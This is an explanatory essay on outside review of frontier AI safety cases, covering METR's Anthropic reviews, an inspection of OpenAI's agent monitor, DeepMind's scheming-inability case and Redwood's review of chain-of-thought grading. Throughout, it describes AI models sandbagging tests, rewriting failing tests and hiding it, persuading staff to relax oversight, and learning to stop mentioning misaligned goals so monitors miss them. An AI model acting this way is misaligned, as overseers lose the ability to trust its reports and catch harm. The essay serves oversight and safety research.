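Staff know things that nobody has written down, such as which folder everyone uses or which test people have stopped trusting. In its 2025 review, METR asked follow-up questions in writing and in interviews with employees. One set of follow-ups helped Anthropic notice that its staff had miscommunicated about training methods that might make chains of thought harder to monitor. Each group's account could look correct until someone compared them, so no single document contained the error.

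Interviews are less reliable as measurements. During METR's 2026 assessment, one Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI help. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster progress. In informal Slack polls, staff said that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. Brinsa notes that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast. If a claim rests only on an employee's memory, the reviewer should look for a record that confirms it.

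Approvals, minutes, messages, bug reports and version histories record who knew what and when. They show whether the developer relied on the faulty claim and when someone first doubted it. The external reviewers of DeepMind's safety case lacked this information, so they couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide anything. Even a single date can help. Anthropic told METR when certain unreleased models became available to most of its employees. A safety case about internal use had to be ready by that date, and a reviewer who knew only the public release dates could not check whether it was.

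Suppose an engineer at the invented company had reported the shared folder in April and a manager had closed the report without checking. The catch rate would be just as wrong, but the company would have a second fault, in how it handles warnings, and the reviewer would have a reason to read other reports that the same manager closed. She can't use records of this kind to determine whether the monitor works, and they leave out anything that people settled in conversation.

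### Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report

METR had very different access for its reviews of two sections of the August risk report. The first review, published on 20 October, covered misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Jurkovic and colleagues call this review "relatively lightweight". They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report.

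Anthropic had raised its own estimate of this risk from "very low" in February to "low". Its argument has eight main claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that appears only in certain situations, and that the list of threats is sufficient. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. That verdict depends on the facts Anthropic reported. From the report alone, reviewers can judge whether the claims, if true, would justify the conclusion, but not whether the tests happened as the company describes them.

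The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on 5 November. It covered automated research and development, where the danger is that AI speeds up AI research so much that new risks arrive faster than people can prepare for them. Anthropic gave METR the private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a capability level meant to give warning before the risk itself is high.

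METR based part of its reasoning on Anthropic's own figures in the private report. It calculated from them that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative for readers than "less than two".

METR also made its own estimate in a companion study. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that by October Anthropic's models were probably getting better at clearly defined tasks at roughly double the pace seen between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence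 interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices in the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It said the difference might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, which fits its view that catastrophic risk was low in July.

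The two reviews dealt with different risks, so comparing them doesn't cleanly show what more access achieves. METR's May review is a better comparison because it concerned the same section of the previous risk report. METR accepted in both May and November that catastrophic risk was low. In May it complained that the evidence was inadequate, while by November it could say more specifically that the company had plausibly crossed a particular line. The models had improved in the meantime, so access can't fully explain the change, but some of the material clearly made a difference.

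The private report was the easiest part to review. A reviewer could have found the gap between "not yet by a factor of 2" and "plausible we do exceed" in an afternoon, and METR needed only the report's figures to calculate 1.97.

Reviewers also needed Anthropic to share the scores of unreleased models. It shared results for Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still support the case for a single jump in capability, after which progress continued at the old rate. The internal models made a lasting change in the rate of progress look more likely and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

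The interviews and compute data helped METR judge the cause but did not settle it. METR's team disagreed, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. In the published version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report together with Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold had already been passed, whereas the official review called this "plausible".

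So the extra access changed METR's view of how close Anthropic was to a threshold, but not its overall judgement of the risk. After an error, closeness to a threshold may matter more. In the invented case, the whole dispute is about whether the monitor misses slightly more or slightly fewer than 60 harmful acts per million tasks, so a reviewer who can say only that the number is low has not resolved it.

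### The inspection at OpenAI

OpenAI let outside reviewers examine one of its safeguards directly. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to inspect the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They were escorted on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. The inspection found weaknesses, and OpenAI later told the two organisations that it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards.

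METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their summary on 22 October. They had assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it during the assessment. Their findings therefore describe a version that no longer exists. Citing the inspection as evidence that the present system is safe would require a second inspection, in which reviewers could examine the corrected code and repeat whatever exposed the weaknesses.

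The reviews differ most in how much the reviewers could check themselves. In the table, "not specified" refers to METR's summary of its May review.

| Review | Documents | Data | Staff access | Duration | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, May 2026, on automated research in Anthropic's February report | Risk report | Some non-public material, partly from an earlier review | Not specified | Not specified | Risk very low, but the report's evidence was inadequate |
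| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026, on misalignment in Anthropic's August report | Internal risk report | None | None | "Relatively lightweight" | Risk low, with doubts about the methodology |
| METR, November 2026, on automated research in Anthropic's August report | Private risk report | Benchmark scores, training compute, headcount, use of AI | About 15 interviews | About 11 weeks, equal to 2.5 full-time staff | Risk low, but an early-warning threshold plausibly crossed |
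| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Internal documentation | Internal code | Some technical staff | Three weeks, one researcher each | Weaknesses found, which OpenAI says it has fixed |

METR's November work at Anthropic took more than six person-months, and the inspection at OpenAI took about six person-weeks. The shorter inspection went deeper in some respects. Its two researchers could read the code of the system they were judging, while METR worked from records and interviews and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. The right kind of review depends on the error. A reviewer checking the invented company's monitor would learn more from three weeks with its code and training data than from eleven weeks of benchmark scores.

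### Four levels of assurance

Readers of a review need to know how much to trust it, but "an outside expert has checked this" could describe any row of the table. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. At higher levels, auditors have access to more information, examine more of the company and rely less on its unverified claims.

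- At AAL-1 the auditors rely heavily on information from the company. They can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system, and these hold only if the information was accurate.
- At AAL-2 they have greater access to non-public information and depend less on the company's statements. They can draw conclusions about risks across the company, including those from its internal use of AI and its decision-making.
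- At AAL-3 they take still fewer assumptions for granted, but cannot yet exclude the possibility that the company has deceived them about something important.
- At AAL-4 they can rule out such deception.

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice in January 2026 and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. They see AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons, and the paper calls for research to change this.

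The 2026 reviews fit the AAL scale only roughly. The October review relied entirely on a document Anthropic wrote, so its conclusions are subject to the AAL-1 condition. The November assessment had much of the non-public information that AAL-2 calls for, but it covered only one question rather than the whole company.

AAL-2 should be enough for most errors in a safety case. The invented company mixed up its test and training data by accident and has no reason to falsify its file records, so a reviewer who can read them will find the problem. But if the record of decisions shows that someone hid the contamination, the reviewer can no longer trust records that the same people control. She would then need AAL-4, which nobody can provide at present. The company might have to produce new evidence under her supervision, because re-checking the old evidence could not restore confidence in it.

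### Trade secrets, security and staff time

Developers object to deep access because it could reveal how they build their models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's November report on these grounds. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as writing that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But Anthropic had shown METR the redacted details, so his argument supports limiting what reviewers publish and gives little reason to deny them access.

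Some material may be too sensitive even for that. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read it on the developer's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. They also suggest letting an AI system analyse the material and give the auditors only a summary. After an error, this is a weaker substitute because a summary can omit a crucial detail.

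AI companies also fear that evaluators who work on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI's arrangement addresses much of this concern by keeping the researcher's laptop in the building, so she can't leave with files. She could still take ideas to a rival, and Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before anyone moves between auditing and industry to reduce that risk.

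If the reviewer works on a company device, the developer may be able to see what she opens and which tests she prepares. Any new transcripts she writes to test a repaired monitor stop being a fair test once the engineers repairing it see them. The two sides can prevent this by keeping her test material in a separate area that the engineering team can't read, with a log of every access.

Outside review takes staff time, but the amount is easy to overstate. METR held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic in eleven weeks. Even at two hours each, they would total about 30 hours, less than one employee's working week. Finding and assembling old records takes longer, especially when nobody labelled them. A developer can do most of this work before any error occurs, rather than during a pause, by keeping past versions of models and graders and an up-to-date inventory of tests.

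A developer may still refuse a request. Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and midway through the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about that division. A company may have good reasons to refuse, but the burden of proof in a safety case lies with the developer. If the invented company won't show the reviewer what its monitor was trained on, she can't confirm that the new test is clean, and claim C stays withdrawn.

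## How reviewers test the argument

Even with every record she asks for, a reviewer still has to judge whether the evidence justifies the conclusion. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for doing this. It aims for a case that leaves no credible doubt that could change the decision. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes three stages: building the argument that the system is safe, looking for defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument) and trying to resolve them, and judging whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. An outside reviewer usually receives an argument the developer has already built, so she has to take it apart before she can challenge it.

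### Assurance 2.0 step by step

The reviewer first establishes which decision the safety case supports and exactly what the developer claims. In the invented example, the limit of 60 missed acts per million tasks makes the claim precise. If the developer had promised only that missed acts would be "acceptably rare", she couldn't judge whether a catch rate of 92% was good enough.

Next she describes the model, its tools and memory, the monitor, the networks the agent can reach and the people who can stop it. She can then check whether the company tested the same setup it plans to deploy.

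She then checks each inference. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* works through an example in which a developer claims that it could detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. The developer supports this with three claims about monitoring incidents, revising the safety case and following an emergency protocol. All three could be true and the process could still take ten days if staff wait between steps. The argument therefore needs a side-claim, an extra premise that makes the inference work, stating that staff carry out the steps in sequence without delay. Once the developer has written this down, a reviewer can ask whether it would hold if the attack began on a public holiday.

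With the side-claims in place, the logic can be simple. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend only two rules: if several claims are each true, they are true together, and if P is true and P implies Q, then Q is true. An argument built this way is valid, meaning its conclusion must be true if its premises are. But evidence rarely settles completely whether the premises are true. In the same example, the developer has successfully tested its emergency protocol, but the test supports the claim only if it resembled a real emergency. Evidence that staff ignore the protocol under pressure would be a defeater.

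The fourth step is to list the defeaters for every claim, inference and piece of evidence. The paper recommends including "safety-case red-teamers" from outside the company, whose job is to find flaws.

The reviewer can then combine the most serious doubts into a counter-case, a structured argument that the developer has not justified its conclusion. In the invented case, she might base one on the doubt that the agent's real attempts are better hidden than the test transcripts. A list of defeaters would include this doubt, but the counter-case would also show that a small difference is enough, since the agent fails if the monitor misses slightly more than 6% of attempts instead of 5%.

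Finally, she judges which doubts remain and whether they could change the decision. If she suspects that the agent makes 900 harmful attempts per million tasks rather than 1,000, she can leave the question open, because the agent passes either way. But a doubt about whether the monitor catches 95% or 93% of those attempts has to be resolved, because it could change the decision. If the company wants to proceed without resolving such a doubt, somebody has to estimate the risk and take responsibility for accepting it.

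### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes the fullest outside use of this method on a frontier model. The reviewers came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Bloomfield, an inventor of Assurance 2.0, was one of the paper's seven authors, so the paper's favourable view of Assurance 2.0 is partly his own.

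DeepMind's argument that a misaligned Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm had two branches. The first was that a model would need two abilities to cause such harm: stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and at least basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances that it can use to pursue a goal. The second was that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, as shown by its results on a set of test tasks.

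The reviewers thought DeepMind's argument was clearer than most public justifications for deploying a frontier model, and they praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and some of its own doubts. But they had trouble with the first step because DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". In another paper, it had described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers therefore had to define severe harm themselves, as a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The scope of the claim also varied. In its diagram, DeepMind claimed that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but in the text it mostly discussed harm through scheming.

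Besides leaving "internal deployment" vague, DeepMind had supplied no model of the deployed system, so the reviewers made one with 11 components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve the agent's work. DeepMind's tests covered only one component, the language model, but the others can make up for what it lacks. For example, its instructions or notes saved from earlier sessions may contain information about its surroundings that it would otherwise lack.

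DeepMind said the case applied to "immediate successors" of the tested models within four months. But this limit was informal, and DeepMind named no measurable sign that would show the case had expired sooner.

### Where the inferences failed

The reviewers disputed the premise that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness. A stealthy model without situational awareness could get the information it needs from its instructions, and a situationally aware model without stealth could persuade employees to relax their oversight. If either ability can be enough, DeepMind would have to show that the model lacks both. The reviewers recommended rewriting the argument to show this.

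They also found little support for the premise about stealth, which DeepMind had based on a comparison with the oversight of human employees. This comparison assumes that ordinary oversight really has prevented severe harm by insiders, that companies will watch AI agents at least as closely as they watch employees, and that AI resembles humans in the ways that matter for oversight. DeepMind itself had noted reasons to doubt the last two assumptions. For example, an AI can act much faster than a person, and a company may save money by supervising it less.

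To test the first assumption, the reviewers looked for severe harm that had occurred under ordinary oversight without stealth. They found two counter-examples. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single change got through ordinary controls into a system where mistakes were very expensive.

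Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, which weakens the example. The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike incidents were also accidents, whereas DeepMind was writing about sabotage. But a saboteur could submit the same faulty update that CrowdStrike did and call it an accident, so CrowdStrike is a good reason to doubt that a single destructive act requires exceptional stealth. The premise is more plausible for a scheme that a model would have to conceal over many steps.

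The published list contains 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted. DeepMind had said that its case would hold in the near future despite these doubts, but it had not estimated the risk they posed or explained why that risk was acceptable. By the standards of Assurance 2.0, the case was therefore incomplete even before the reviewers added anything.

### Three counter-cases

The reviewers developed three counter-cases. In each, they argued that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

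The reviewers' first objection was that the test results could not show that the model lacked dangerous abilities. A model might deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and DeepMind had acknowledged this possibility but not ruled it out. The tests also overlapped, since nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to complete its task. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and two others were weak evidence against it. More generally, the reviewers objected that systems that could cause severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that no known method can demonstrate this for conventional systems through testing from the outside alone.

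The second counter-case was about human oversight. An AI can produce more work than people have time to check, and copies of the same model may all make the same mistake. Reviewers get tired and can come to trust a system that is usually right. In DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions without being detected 35–56% of the time.

The third point was that tests of a product are not enough without evidence about the company that makes it. A test result for one version of a model is weak evidence about the next version unless the company controls its changes carefully. The results also depend on the test software, which an internally deployed model might be able to alter. The reviewers wanted evidence that the company had competent safety staff and that somebody had the authority to stop a deployment. The contaminated test in the invented case is a failure of this sort.

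DeepMind's reliance on oversight also limits who else could use its argument, because a customer who buys the model does not get DeepMind's oversight with it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, which shares two authors with the review, classifies the argument as a control argument, meaning that safeguards would prevent the harm. DeepMind had presented it as an argument about the model's inability. The paper predicts that true inability arguments will stop working for the most capable models, and it cites the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a sign that such models are becoming stealthier and more situationally aware.

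### What the reviewers found less useful

Two of the reviewers tried to weigh the evidence formally by asking, for each claim, whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They concluded that the stealth tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They reached a similar conclusion about situational awareness.

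The same approach explains why nine similar tests are worth much less than nine different ones. If C is a claim, E₁ is the first piece of evidence and E₂ is the second, then

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

The left side is the factor by which the second piece of evidence raises confidence in the claim. It is large only if the second result would have been unlikely if the claim were false. Suppose a model without situational awareness always fails tests for it, and after one test a reviewer is 50% confident that a particular model lacks it. If the next test is nearly identical, she might already expect a failure with 95% probability, so a failure raises her confidence only to about 53% (0.5 / 0.95). If the next test is quite different and she expects a failure with 60% probability, a failure raises her confidence to about 83% (0.5 / 0.6).

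The two reviewers valued the exercise because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but they reported that its outputs "were not directly useful". The probabilities were highly subjective and the tests overlapped. More importantly, the main disagreement was about whether the tests measured the right abilities, which no way of combining scores could resolve. The team did not assess overall confidence in the case because too many defeaters remained unresolved.

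The reviewers spent much of their time reconstructing material that DeepMind may already have had, such as an analysis of possible hazards. They wrote that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and requested the missing documents before doing more work. They recommended that developers state which parts of their argument are weakest and what evidence would overturn it.

It is also hard to tell how much Assurance 2.0 contributed. Every team member read the case alone before the structured analysis began, and many of the later findings were already among their first doubts. More experienced members spotted more. Some good points from that first reading never made it into the detailed analysis, including the objection that DeepMind treated scheming as something a model either can or can't do, when a model might be partly able to scheme. The team had studied the method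 the week before, so it may have helped them even during that first reading. But nobody tested this by giving the same case to equally experienced people without the method.

### Why confidence figures can mislead

A safety case usually ends in a flat statement, such as that a system poses no unacceptable risk, and the decision-maker will want to know how far to trust it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares this to a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun and such forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20, she can be 95% confident in this one. This confidence is separate from any probability in the claim itself. In the invented case, for example, a reviewer might be 90% confident in claim B, which is that the agent attempts harm in at most 1 in 1,000 tasks.

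One way to estimate confidence in a whole case is to put a probability on each of the lowest-level claims and combine them. If all the claims have to be true, Assurance 2.0 has two methods. One multiplies the probabilities together, and the other adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. The paper applied both to a fragment of a cyberattack case with seven parts. To be 95% confident in the fragment, one would have to be 99.3% confident in each part:

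- Multiplying gives 0.993⁷, or about 95%.
- Adding the doubts gives 7 × 0.7% = 4.9%, which also leaves about 95%.

If each of the seven parts had a confidence of 95%, the first method would give 70% and the second 65%. A full safety case has many more parts. With 50 parts at 99.3% each, multiplying gives only about 70%. A low total may therefore mean that the case is weak, or just that it is detailed.

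Reviewers can also make the opposite error and place too much confidence in a claim because two lines of evidence support it. The second line adds less confidence if it shares a weakness with the first. DeepMind's case required only that Gemini 2.5 Pro lack either stealth or situational awareness. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident that it lacks each one. If her doubts are independent, the probability that it has both is 0.1 × 0.1, so she can be 99% confident in the case. But if half of each doubt is the possibility that the model was sandbagging, which would invalidate both sets of tests, she can be only about 95% confident, and is about five times as likely to be wrong.

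The figures for the individual claims are often guesses too. The paper proposes producing them with the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates over several rounds, but using language models instead of experts. This makes the process easier to reproduce and inspect. But models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes, so a reproducible figure could still be wrong.

Many specialists distrust such figures. In interviews cited by the paper, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of numerical methods and only one had a positive view. An earlier study by Graydon and Holloway found that these methods sometimes gave implausible results and that their supporters generally illustrated them with examples rather than testing them. Bloomfield and Rushby think Assurance 2.0 avoids the worst of these problems because it applies numbers only to arguments that have already passed a logical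 check. But they say the absolute values for higher-level claims mean little, and recommend using them only for comparisons.

A comparison can still help a developer decide what to work on first. The paper suggests ranking defeaters by how likely they are to be correct, how much they would reduce confidence, whether they would break the logic of the argument and how much effort they would take to resolve. This ranking may be right even if every probability behind it is somewhat wrong. But a company that deploys a model because its confidence is 95% and its threshold is 94% relies on precision the method doesn't have.

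A precise target has the same problem if nobody can say where it came from. The paper on understanding includes a trial safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional robot maker that wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. The case's main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. The team divided this figure among different sources of harm but recorded, as an open defeater, that it had not derived the figure from anything.

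### When the review follows an error

In a first review, a defeater is a doubt that may turn out to be wrong. A known error is a confirmed defeater, so the reviewer doesn't need to debate whether to take it seriously. She has to trace which claims it affects and ask why the original argument did not expose it, since other errors may have been missed for the same reason.

In the invented case, the test of the monitor supports claim C only with the side-claim that the monitor had never seen the test transcripts. The reviewer should look for this side-claim in the original case and in the record of doubts that the company considered. What she finds determines where to look next:

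- If nobody wrote the side-claim down, there was nothing for the earlier reviewers to challenge. She should look for similar gaps wherever the company relies on a test result, including the trial tasks behind claim B.
- If the company wrote it down without evidence, the earlier reviewers accepted an assertion. She should list the other side-claims that have no evidence behind them.
- If someone raised the doubt and the company dismissed it, she should read the reasons and reopen other doubts that it dismissed for similar ones.
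- If the doubt was still open when a manager approved the deployment, the argument did expose the problem and the manager accepted the risk. She should examine the other risks that the same manager accepted.

She should do as much of this as possible before hearing the developer's explanation of the error. The reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend that outsiders make their own assessment first so that the developer's view doesn't influence them. The risk is greater after an error because the first explanation may be wrong, as it was when Anthropic attributed its hacking incidents mainly to operational failures.

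The developer will normally offer a repaired argument, and the reviewer has to check that it deals with the old doubts. The RobotCorp trial is a useful model. The team had inherited DeepMind's premise that oversight works as well on AI as on humans. It withdrew the premise because no measurement could confirm or refute it, but left it in the document, marked as withdrawn. The team replaced it with the testable claim that the company's checks would stop at least a set share of deliberately planted harmful code changes, without raising more false alarms than the staff could handle.

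The team then recorded what had happened to each of the ten defeaters that applied to the oversight argument, so that a reviewer could see whether each doubt had been resolved or just dropped in the rewriting. Four were now irrelevant, including the objection that an AI might write better code than its reviewers, because the company's new claim did not assume that a reviewer could outsmart the agent. Three objections about timing needed separate answers. Of the remaining three, the team dealt with one only partly, left one to the robots' physical safety controls, and deliberately left the last, about sandbagging, out of this part of the case. RobotCorp is fictional, so there is no evidence that its new checks would work.

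A repaired argument can also be coherent for the wrong reasons. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* calls this "pathological coherence" and lists questions for detecting it, such as whether the company has excluded awkward facts or made the case work only by narrowing the system's boundary. For example, the invented company might redefine "harmful act" to exclude the kinds that its monitor often misses. The catch rate would rise above 94% again, even though neither the agent nor the monitor had changed. Narrowing the claim is legitimate if the company also narrows what the agent can do, for example by removing its access to the systems where those acts are possible.

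The reviewer should also recheck any confidence figures in the original case. Suppose the company was 99% confident in each of 20 independent claims. Even if those figures were right, there was an 18% chance that at least one claim was false, so a single error doesn't show that the company was overconfident. Three false claims would occur only about once in 1,000 such cases, so if she finds three, she should stop relying on the company's figures.

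The developer loses money during a pause, so four person-months may be too long for a review. In DeepMind's case, several experienced people uncovered many of the problems just by reading the argument separately and comparing their doubts, which suggests starting that way. Reviewers could then reject an inadequate repair quickly and save the detailed analysis for one that survives the first reading. A quick reading is not enough to approve a restart, because the reviewers of DeepMind's case needed the longer analysis to discover, for example, how similar its tests were to each other.

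The people who approve the repaired case may be the same ones who approved the faulty one. The paper on understanding proposes several tests of whether a decision-maker grasps a safety case. In one, an expert plants an error in the case and asks her to find it. The team has not yet tried these tests on anyone. After a real error, the expert could plant a similar one, such as a second test whose data overlaps with the training data. If the manager who accepted the 95% catch rate misses it, the company should find someone else to approve the restart.

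## How reviewers test the evidence: accidental grading of chains of thought

DeepMind's reviewers looked for doubts in a case with no known error, whereas Redwood Research started from an error that had already been found. OpenAI had discovered the error in the training of some recent models and collected evidence that it had done little harm. It gave Redwood an early draft of its findings, and Redwood explained what the evidence could and couldn't rule out in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026).

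During reinforcement learning, OpenAI uses language models to read the transcript of each attempt at a task and score it. The fault was that, in part of the training, these graders could also read the model's chain of thought. One affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the fault also affected GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI aims to avoid putting "strong optimization pressure" directly on chains of thought. It discovered the fault by scanning earlier runs with a system it had built to detect this kind of training automatically.

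### How grading can teach concealment

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever preceded a high score. Suppose the invented company's coding agent can't fix a bug and writes in its chain of thought that it will change the failing test instead. A grader that sees only the finished code may miss the trick and give full marks, so writing down the plan doesn't lower the agent's score. A grader that reads the chain of thought will notice the trick and give a low score. The agent can then score higher either by fixing bugs honestly or by changing tests without mentioning it. The second may be easier to learn, and the agent can learn it without intending to deceive anyone.

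If this happens, developers lose a useful safeguard. In 2025 OpenAI described a monitor that read an agent's chain of thought along with its actions and was very successful at flagging attempts to cheat on software tests. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper on how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning, found that monitors given only the chain of thought did much better than those given only actions and final answers.

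In the invented case, concealment would lower the monitor's catch rate (claim C). It would also weaken claim B (at most 1 attempt in 1,000 tasks) if staff had counted attempts by reading the agent's reasoning. Claim A would mostly hold, since capability tests measure what the agent can do.

### OpenAI's evidence

OpenAI compared the scores of a grader that could read the chain of thought with those of a "blind" grader that couldn't. Any two graders sometimes disagree for trivial reasons, so it also compared two versions of the blind grader with slightly different prompts. The two pairs of graders agreed at similar rates, so access to the chain of thought seemed to affect scores about as little as a small change in the prompt's wording.

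OpenAI also checked whether the models had become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) divides the company's tests for this into intervention, process and outcome-property tests. In an intervention test, researchers change something about the task and see whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought that the change affected the model's behaviour. The monitorability score is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while one that is right 90% of the time in both kinds of case scores 0.81.

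The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. This is reassuring, but other changes could have masked some damage. OpenAI has found that monitorability improves as chains of thought get longer, so a model that learned both to think longer and to conceal more might keep the same score.

Rerunning training can address this problem. If two runs differ only in the fault, any other change during training happens in both and can't explain a difference between them. OpenAI reran training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the monitorability score was unaffected. It did not rerun training for GPT-5.4 Thinking, even though concealment probably matters more in a model built to reason at length before it answers.

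Finally, OpenAI ran experiments to find out how much grading makes a model start to obscure its reasoning. It tried various amounts of reinforcement learning and looked for changes in properties of the chain of thought, such as how confident it sounded. None of these amounts was enough to change those properties. All but one of the experiments affected more samples than the fault had in any released model.

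### A rare effect that the tests could miss

Redwood accepted that these results rule out a large and easily measured effect. It was worried about a small one, and described a scenario that is consistent with the published evidence:

- In 0.1% of the affected trajectories, the model mentions in its chain of thought that it has a misaligned goal of seeking power.
- The grader gives a lower score in those trajectories and in no others.
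- During training the model learns to stop mentioning the goal, and its chain of thought doesn't change in any other important way.

The comparison of graders would probably miss this. Redwood guesses that two blind graders with different prompts might disagree on 3% of trajectories. In a sample of 10,000, that would be 300 disagreements, give or take about 17 by chance, and the scenario would add only ten more. Redwood thought the comparison could not rule out even an effect on 1% of trajectories.

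The monitorability score could miss it too. The tests measure whether a monitor can detect certain behaviours, and a model could stop mentioning its goals without making any of those behaviours harder to detect. Redwood had read *Monitoring Monitorability* and had no major objection to the method, so its concern was about what the score leaves out. Rerunning the training would not help either if researchers compared the two runs only by this score.

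The scenario needs very few trajectories. If 1.5% of all trajectories had the faulty grader and 0.1% of those mentioned the goal, the fault changed the score in 0.0015% of all trajectories, or 15 in a million. (Redwood's review gives the product as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high.)

That could still be a lot of training. Redwood suggests that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes, which would make 0.0015% equal to 150 million tokens. Redwood gets up to 1.5 billion because in that calculation it assumes that the chain of thought changed the score in 1% of affected trajectories. It argues that even this tiny fraction of the run may be more reinforcement learning than in almost any study of how quickly such training damages monitorability. Correcting the multiplication makes the fraction ten times smaller, which weakens the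 argument. Outsiders can't tell whether the argument still holds, because OpenAI treats the scale of its training as commercially sensitive.

OpenAI's own experiments are a partial answer, since they involved more affected samples than the real fault. Redwood found them compelling for the properties OpenAI had measured. But a model might learn to sound more confident faster or slower than it learns to stop mentioning a rare goal. Redwood wanted OpenAI to repeat the experiments with properties like the mention of rare goals. One way would be to start with a model that occasionally reveals such a goal, grade its chains of thought for a known number of trajectories, and count how often it still reveals the goal.

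Redwood also asked for a better measure of how much the chain of thought had influenced the scores. OpenAI could run graders with and without access to the chain of thought, using several prompts for each to reduce the noise from wording. It could then divide the average difference between their scores by the standard deviation of the scores during training.

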